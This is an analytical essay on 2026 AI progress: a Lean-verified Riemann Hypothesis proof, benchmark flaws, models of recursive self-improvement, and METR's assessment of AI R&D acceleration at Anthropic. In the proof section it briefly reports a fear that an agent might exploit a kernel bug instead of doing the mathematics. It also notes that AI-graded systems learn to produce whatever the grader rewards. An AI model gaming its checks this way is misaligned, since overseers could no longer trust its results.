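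On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows logically from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Early reports called the claim unverified, but that changed within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct.

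They first checked that the code states the right theorem. A proof can pass every logical test and still be worthless if its author has defined the terms so that they state an easier claim. Here the statement came from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's version more than a year before anyone had a proof. Two separate programs confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's.

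Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added axiom that assumed the result. He ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped write the proof. This connection isn't worrying because Claude only ran ordinary checking programs and did not judge the proof itself. Sutherland also published the files so that anyone could repeat the checks.

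The kernel could have a bug, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, though he had not seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent, which few mathematicians worry about. Con-leche accepted the proof in a little over three minutes.

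It is therefore reasonable to treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader version that Alpöge hopes to prove with the same method.

Lean can verify a proof that nobody fully understands. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof may be less complicated than its length suggests. Datta reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, which would mean that well over 99% of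 the code was unnecessary. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny, and its president noted that they predate AI.

Lean also cannot be used to determine who had which idea, and Claude's name does not appear in the certificate. Alpöge says he chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. So the achievement belongs to a very good mathematician working with a machine, and it is unclear how far Claude would have got alone or with a mediocre partner.

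A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shown it to colleagues months before. The draft is incomplete, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the gaps can be filled, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI in 2026. The machine's advantage would then be speed, and perhaps the ability to write out every step for a computer to check.

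Even so, few people expected it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In August, Anthropic itself had said it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

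Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem because they think solving it will take a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody can tell whether the proof contains either until people have understood it. If it does, it will be good evidence that machines can have better ideas than people, as well as more of them. An enormous but routine combination of known methods would mainly be evidence that machines can carry out very long pieces of work.

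Yates (2026) concludes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavours. That is a fair description of solving well-posed problems, but mathematicians also choose which problems to pose, invent concepts and explain why things are true. Tao has complained that AI companies produce answers without such insight and rarely disclose failed attempts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Undisclosed failures weaken the evidence, because a company that attempts a thousand famous problems and announces the five it solves has a less impressive system than one that attempts only five and solves them all.

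### Persuasion and forecasting

It is easy to check whether a machine is right in mathematics. There is less evidence from human affairs, but it also suggests that machines can outperform people. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

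This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are close to the limit of persuasive ability. But their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and many donors are glad to have given, so this does not quite refute it. Neither test resembles a negotiation between people who have known each other for years and will have to deal with each other again.

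Part of the machines' advantage may be that they know a lot and write quickly. A human debater could hardly produce twenty relevant statistics in a few seconds. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims. The systems that did so most were also less accurate.

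The main result in forecasting comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and programs predict the same real events. An AI system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth in summer 2025, and an AI entrant has since won the cup. That win is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but luck matters when there are only a few dozen questions. The scoring also rewards forecasters who answer every question early and keep updating, which is tedious for people but easy for a program. A better test would compare AI over several years with the combined forecast of a team of the best human forecasters, since such teams usually beat their individual members.

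### Long tasks and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, defined by how long the tasks take skilled people. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon.

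A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR says that measurements above this length are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires many tasks that are too hard for the model, and METR has very few that take a person several days. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200.

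An agent can have a long time horizon without being superhuman. Task lengths are based mostly on the times of people who finished the task, whereas an agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time, which makes it useless for many jobs. METR also publishes a much shorter 80% horizon. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons is larger than the simplest account of errors predicts. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its chance of completing a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t ≈ 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should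 be about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the actual figure was 27. The model evidently failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, unlike a competent person, who can do nearly all the half-hour tasks in their own field.

An agent that fails half the time can still be valuable if its work is easy to check. A user can run it ten times and keep an attempt that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 99.9% of the time. This is much of the reason unreliable systems can do so well in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean quickly rejects failed attempts. The method doesn't work for surgery, where a failed attempt can't be discarded.

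### Scores that depend on the test

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% in July. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the model got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

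The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and manages what it can remember. The 62.7% score is from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the foundation treats it as the figure to use when comparing them. The 99.9% score is from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. People are allowed to take notes, so someone who wants to know what a complete system can do might reasonably prefer the higher score. Even that score would only match what ordinary people can do, so it would remove a famous example of AI's weakness without showing that AI can exceed human performance.

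Some benchmarks have turned out to be faulty. Many companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch now rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed, and had to fix its own benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

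A test that rejects correct programs makes a model look worse than it is, and a problem the model has seen before makes it look better. By OpenAI's figures, at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that scored much above 84% must have been lucky on some of those problems or remembered their answers. These faults are a good reason to discount small differences between high scores, but they cannot explain the Riemann proof, because there was no known answer for Claude to remember.

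### Where machines are superhuman

In Go, mathematics and much of programming, a computer can easily check an answer, and a system can practise almost without limit. Developers can let it attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever worked. Persuasion and forecasting meet these conditions less fully. No argument is correct in the way that a proof is, but researchers can measure, across thousands of conversations, whether people changed their minds or gave money. Forecasters have to wait for events to check their predictions, but a system can practise on past questions if it hasn't already learned how they turned out.

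Even when a task is easy to check, a machine also needs to practice it quickly, which robots can't do for much the same reason as self-driving cars. Anyone can see whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher properly, but the robot can't attempt the job a million times in an afternoon. Simulation helps only as far as the simulated plates behave like real ones. Most of LeCun's examples of what machines can't do are tasks like this one.

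In other work, results are hard to check. It may take ten years to find out whether a company's strategy or a peace treaty was wise, and even then people will disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Critics do not agree on which novels are great. There is no good evidence that machines surpass the best people at any of these. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If that pattern lasts, machines will become superhuman in more and more subjects without ever becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

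The list has nonetheless become much broader than it was in AlphaZero's day. The general-purpose models of 2026 write programs, prove theorems and hold conversations. Skill at one task can help with another, since a model that learns to reason carefully about proofs may also reason more carefully about contracts, but how much it helps is still uncertain. The record results come from different systems, some unreleased, and no single system has been the best at everything.

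How people measure ability may explain some of this pattern. Researchers can prove that a machine is superhuman only at tasks they can score, so every proven superhuman skill will be one that is easy to score. A machine with better judgement than any diplomat would look much like a machine that was only competent until its advice had been tested in several crises. The lack of evidence in such fields therefore counts less against machines than failure would, but nobody can yet show that machines are already superhuman there.

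Companies are trying to extend the list by finding ways to check more kinds of work. They pay experts to write detailed marking schemes and use one AI system to grade another. A system trained this way learns to produce what the grader rewards, which may differ from good work. For example, if the grader favours long words, the system will learn to use them even where short ones would be clearer.

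## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

Even if machines can far surpass human ability, they might take centuries to do so. Good expected it to happen quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Chalmers's version relies on his proportionality thesis, that the ability to design intelligent systems grows at least in proportion to intelligence.

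The thesis leaves open how long each design takes. If every machine needs a year to design a successor 10% better than itself, intelligence doubles about every seven years and the growth rate stays constant. Progress speeds up only if better machines also finish sooner or make larger improvements, and it slows down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. An explosion requires AI's contribution to research to grow faster than the research gets harder.

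### A simple model

Economists study this with an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company can do the same job with half as much computing. Let R stand for research effort. Then

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to parallel effort. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress, but in practice some of them duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage improvement that the same team can make in a year by 29%. With β = 1, it cuts it by half.

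Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ/β is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and growth accelerates, while if it is less than 1, they get longer and growth slows. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

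| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the bottom row, that happens within a working lifetime and without adding any chips, so growth that slows down can still produce a large improvement.

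The growth in the top row cannot continue forever. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so an endless series of them would finish in about 7.7 years and leave the software infinitely efficient. That is impossible, because every job takes some minimum number of operations. At some point the remaining savings must become so hard to find that β rises above λ and growth starts to fade. The importance of the explosion depends on how many doublings happen before then. Two would make the software only four times as efficient, while twenty would make it about a million times as efficient.

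### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume very fast growth without giving much support for it. He thinks several things would slow growth, the first being that ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

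In the same figures, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, a λ/β of about 5. This suggests that if chips had been able to do the research themselves, with effort rising in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of only about a third. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but whether AI that improves AI would speed up depends on how quickly they do so in AI research.

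Estimates for software are close to the dividing line. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated λ/β at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. In a 2025 model of an explosion in AI software, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down. But other researchers have estimated that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted,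 which would make the ratio about 2.1. A study of the first stage of training put the growth at 2.5-fold, which would make the ratio about 0.8. These estimates don't settle which side of the line AI research is on.

Thorstad's next objection is that progress may depend on something that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues put this mathematically. Suppose that building a model takes two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. A spurt can also end because a process is nearly as good as it can be. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can never become more than twice as fast.

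He also points to physical limits, such as the energy chips consume and the size of the atoms in them. These limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but they don't show that one could not start. The other two objections are more serious because they could apply from the beginning. Together they show that acceleration is not automatic, although Good supposed it was.

### Whether one system could outpace the rest of the world

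Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a different doubt in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements by people in different places, and that every firm borrows most of what it uses. To overtake everyone else, a single system would have to find improvements to itself faster than all its rivals and suppliers together, and they could copy some of what it found.

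The past few years have mostly gone as Hanson would expect. The leading companies have stayed fairly close to each other, and each depends on chips, tools and published research from elsewhere. Secrecy may weaken his argument, since companies now keep their best models to themselves for months and use them to build the next ones.

Hanson's argument is about whether one project could leave the others behind. It does not rule out all of them speeding up together. In *Economics of the Singularity*, published the same year, he suggested that machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double every week to every month, instead of every fifteen years. Someone can therefore agree with Hanson about lone inventors and still expect several companies to develop superintelligence quickly and at about the same time.

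### Whether chips would hold research back

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. If the company had suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them would have been waiting for chips to run their experiments.

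How much this matters depends on how easily good thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as an airline needs pilots and planes. If it is below 1, adding only one input can raise output only up to a ceiling, whereas above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

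Suppose that labour and computing contribute equally to research, and that a company multiplies its researchers by 100 while its stock of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If it is 1, effort rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and no number of additional researchers could raise it further than that doubling. In that last case, adding AI researchers would soon stop helping, and an intelligence explosion that relied on better software alone would stall.

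In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity using a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their calculation gave 2.58, which would make computing easy to replace. The other gave −0.10, effectively zero, which would make it a severe bottleneck. The second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so the same chips can run fewer and fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

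There are good arguments on both sides. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers may also learn a lot from small models. On the other hand, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in AI methods help mainly in very large models. If that is true of future improvements too, better methods will be of little use without more chips. But it may be that researchers found such methods because they expected to have more chips every year, and would otherwise have looked for different ones.

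Better AI brings in money that companies can use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate loop, which would be slower because it depends on factories, power stations and planning permission. They note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in America in the first three months of 2026.

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismisses the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself as nonsense. He says a system cannot keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the results thoroughly in the real world. This is a good reason to expect delays. But if other inputs could easily replace computing power, software could improve a great deal before better hardware became essential.

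### Whether the loop is already strong enough

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. In reality people still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would make AI progress speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

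- the returns to research, λ/β, which they put at about 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes with a one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks;
- the number of points that more efficient software adds to that score, which they put at about 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

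Only the middle number is missing. The acceleration sustains itself if that number is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each one-point rise in the index increases a company's research productivity by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had increased its research productivity by that much.

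They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The loop therefore seems to be a little over half as strong as it needs to be, and it may be much weaker, because people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them. If the true gain were only twofold, the figure would be about 4%.

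However, the threshold is no more certain than the survey. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI agents went from being a novelty to writing most of the code, so the latest models are probably worth more per point than the early ones. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is most useful for identifying what companies would have to measure.

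### What companies report about themselves

According to an index Anthropic publishes, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In a confidential version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the factor was above 2.

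Measures of activity are even harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a LessWrong discussion of the figure started by the METR researcher Kwa, a reader argued that if engineers had spent half their time on other necessary work, and that work could not go any faster, even instant coding would only double the useful code they produced. An eightfold increase may therefore mean that the other work also sped up, or that much of the new code matters less than the old.

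In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A chart from OpenAI's report, which Willison (2026) describes, shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from about $50 a day in April to about $600 a day in late August. This suggests that researchers found the agents useful, but it doesn't measure what they achieved with them.

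In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If agents are doing far more of the work but are no better at the hardest parts, people may still determine how fast research progresses.

### What agents can do without much help

Outside tests have had mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since, but the agents failed at judgement rather than coding, as sceptics would have predicted.

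Another test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

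Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. It clears those quickly and then adds little, however long it runs. The comparison suggests that an agent's impressive early results may be a poor guide to how much it will add later. A better agent is like a taller robot, though, so the important question is how much higher each new model can reach.

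OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released with that rating. The company's 2025 rules defined that level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Citing the system card, the blogger therandomarchivist reports in the piece *2027* that Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by about 43% on average, and that the smaller model Sol cut it by 15%. These were short experiments, and an improvement that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

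None of this yet amounts to a loop that keeps accelerating without people. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that some systems can make useful changes to themselves and retain them, and in limited settings get better at finding more. The studies do not establish that this improvement can accelerate reliably. But the survey covers only published work, and companies do much of the relevant research in private.

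### The first outside look at the pace

In August 2026 Anthropic let a small team from METR examine some of this private evidence. The team spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

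METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This result is much stronger than the companies' own figures. It also partly answers Naam, because outsiders had seen only released models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from those models alone that the pace had barely changed.

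The result is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

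A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling each year while training compute grew about 4.5-fold, and both contribute to the index in the same way. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year. That is possible, but it would be a very surprising change in so short a time. Some of the measured gain may instead come from training models more directly on the kinds of task the index covers.

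Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons are plausible, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

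Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a review published in May, it had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

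Both figures could be right if chips are a bottleneck. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times as much labour and the same number of chips would raise research effort only 1.85-fold. The close match with METR's estimate is probably a coincidence, since the polls are unreliable and the example is invented. Still, a shortage of chips would produce a large gain for each person and a modest one for the company. METR's researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. They have little confidence in this conclusion, having changed their minds about it several times.

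A doubled pace does not by itself mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. A factory that replaces its hand tools with electric ones may double its output and then stay at the new level. Coding agents may likewise have given Anthropic a single large boost. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI must similarly lead to a larger one in the next generation. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up.

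Telling these cases apart would require tracking the pace of progress over several more generations of models. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, the benefit was a one-time speedup. If it keeps rising while staff and chips grow only as fast as before, the loop is probably sustaining itself. The evidence for now fits both cases, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

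### A fast loop with narrow results

AI research may speed up without producing superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become far better than people at an easily checked task, such as making programs run faster, and only slightly better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. The equations for an accelerating loop would still hold, since they require only that AI keeps getting better at improving AI.

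They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would fit the results so far, which are strongest in code and proofs, and it would fall short of Bostrom's definition. But it might not stay narrow, because such a system could work on how to make models learn from a handful of examples or keep learning while people use them. Solving either problem would help most in fields where AI now has too little feedback to learn from.

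## What experts believe, and how much their opinions show

The evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is hard to interpret, so outsiders often ask what AI researchers think. Researchers have answered surveys on such questions for more than a decade. Most of these surveys cover only when AI will match people, but the answers are often quoted as if they were about superintelligence.

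### Surveys about superintelligence

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey about future progress in AI, and 170 of them (31%) replied. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

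Respondents then had to assume that such a machine existed and estimate how likely machines were to go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. "Most professions" is a weaker standard than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but the question is clearly about something like superintelligence. The thirty-year median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, but 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

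AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asked a similar question in October 2023. The survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited, but only 282 answered this question. They were asked to assume that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their median estimates of the chance that AI would then become "vastly better than humans" as 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The question counted machines as vastly better even if they were only vastly cheaper.

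In another 2023 question, 299 people judged how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. The median range chosen was 41–60%, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

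*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reports this result as 53% of respondents thinking an explosion at least 50% likely. That figure probably includes everyone who chose the 41–60% range, some of whom may have put the chance below 50%. The question also asked about the pace of technology in general, which a respondent could expect to rise tenfold without expecting any machine to meet Bostrom's definition.

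In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers separate questions about AGI and superintelligence, and defined superintelligence much as Bostrom does. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed and 6%, or six people, thought superintelligence did. Another 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, while 13% thought it could take more than 25. The sample is so small that even if Cybernews had picked it at random, the 21% could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction.

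### Surveys about human-level AI

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation.

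| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine slightly better than human workers at every task would meet the survey's definition but not Bostrom's, so it would be wrong to quote 2042 as the year experts expect superintelligence. A rough forecast has to combine two answers. If there is a 50% chance of machines that meet the survey's definition by 2042, and a 60% chance that vastly better ones follow within thirty years, there is a 30% chance of both happening by 2072. The total chance by 2072 would be somewhat higher, because the first machines could arrive after 2042 and the better ones could still follow by then. Multiplying medians from two different surveys is crude, but the result is very different from a 50% chance by 2042.

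Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey with 475 respondents, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough and 26% said they might be. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but they asked different people different questions.

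Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary may still expect AGI soon. About 66% of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% thought AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 18% must have held both views.

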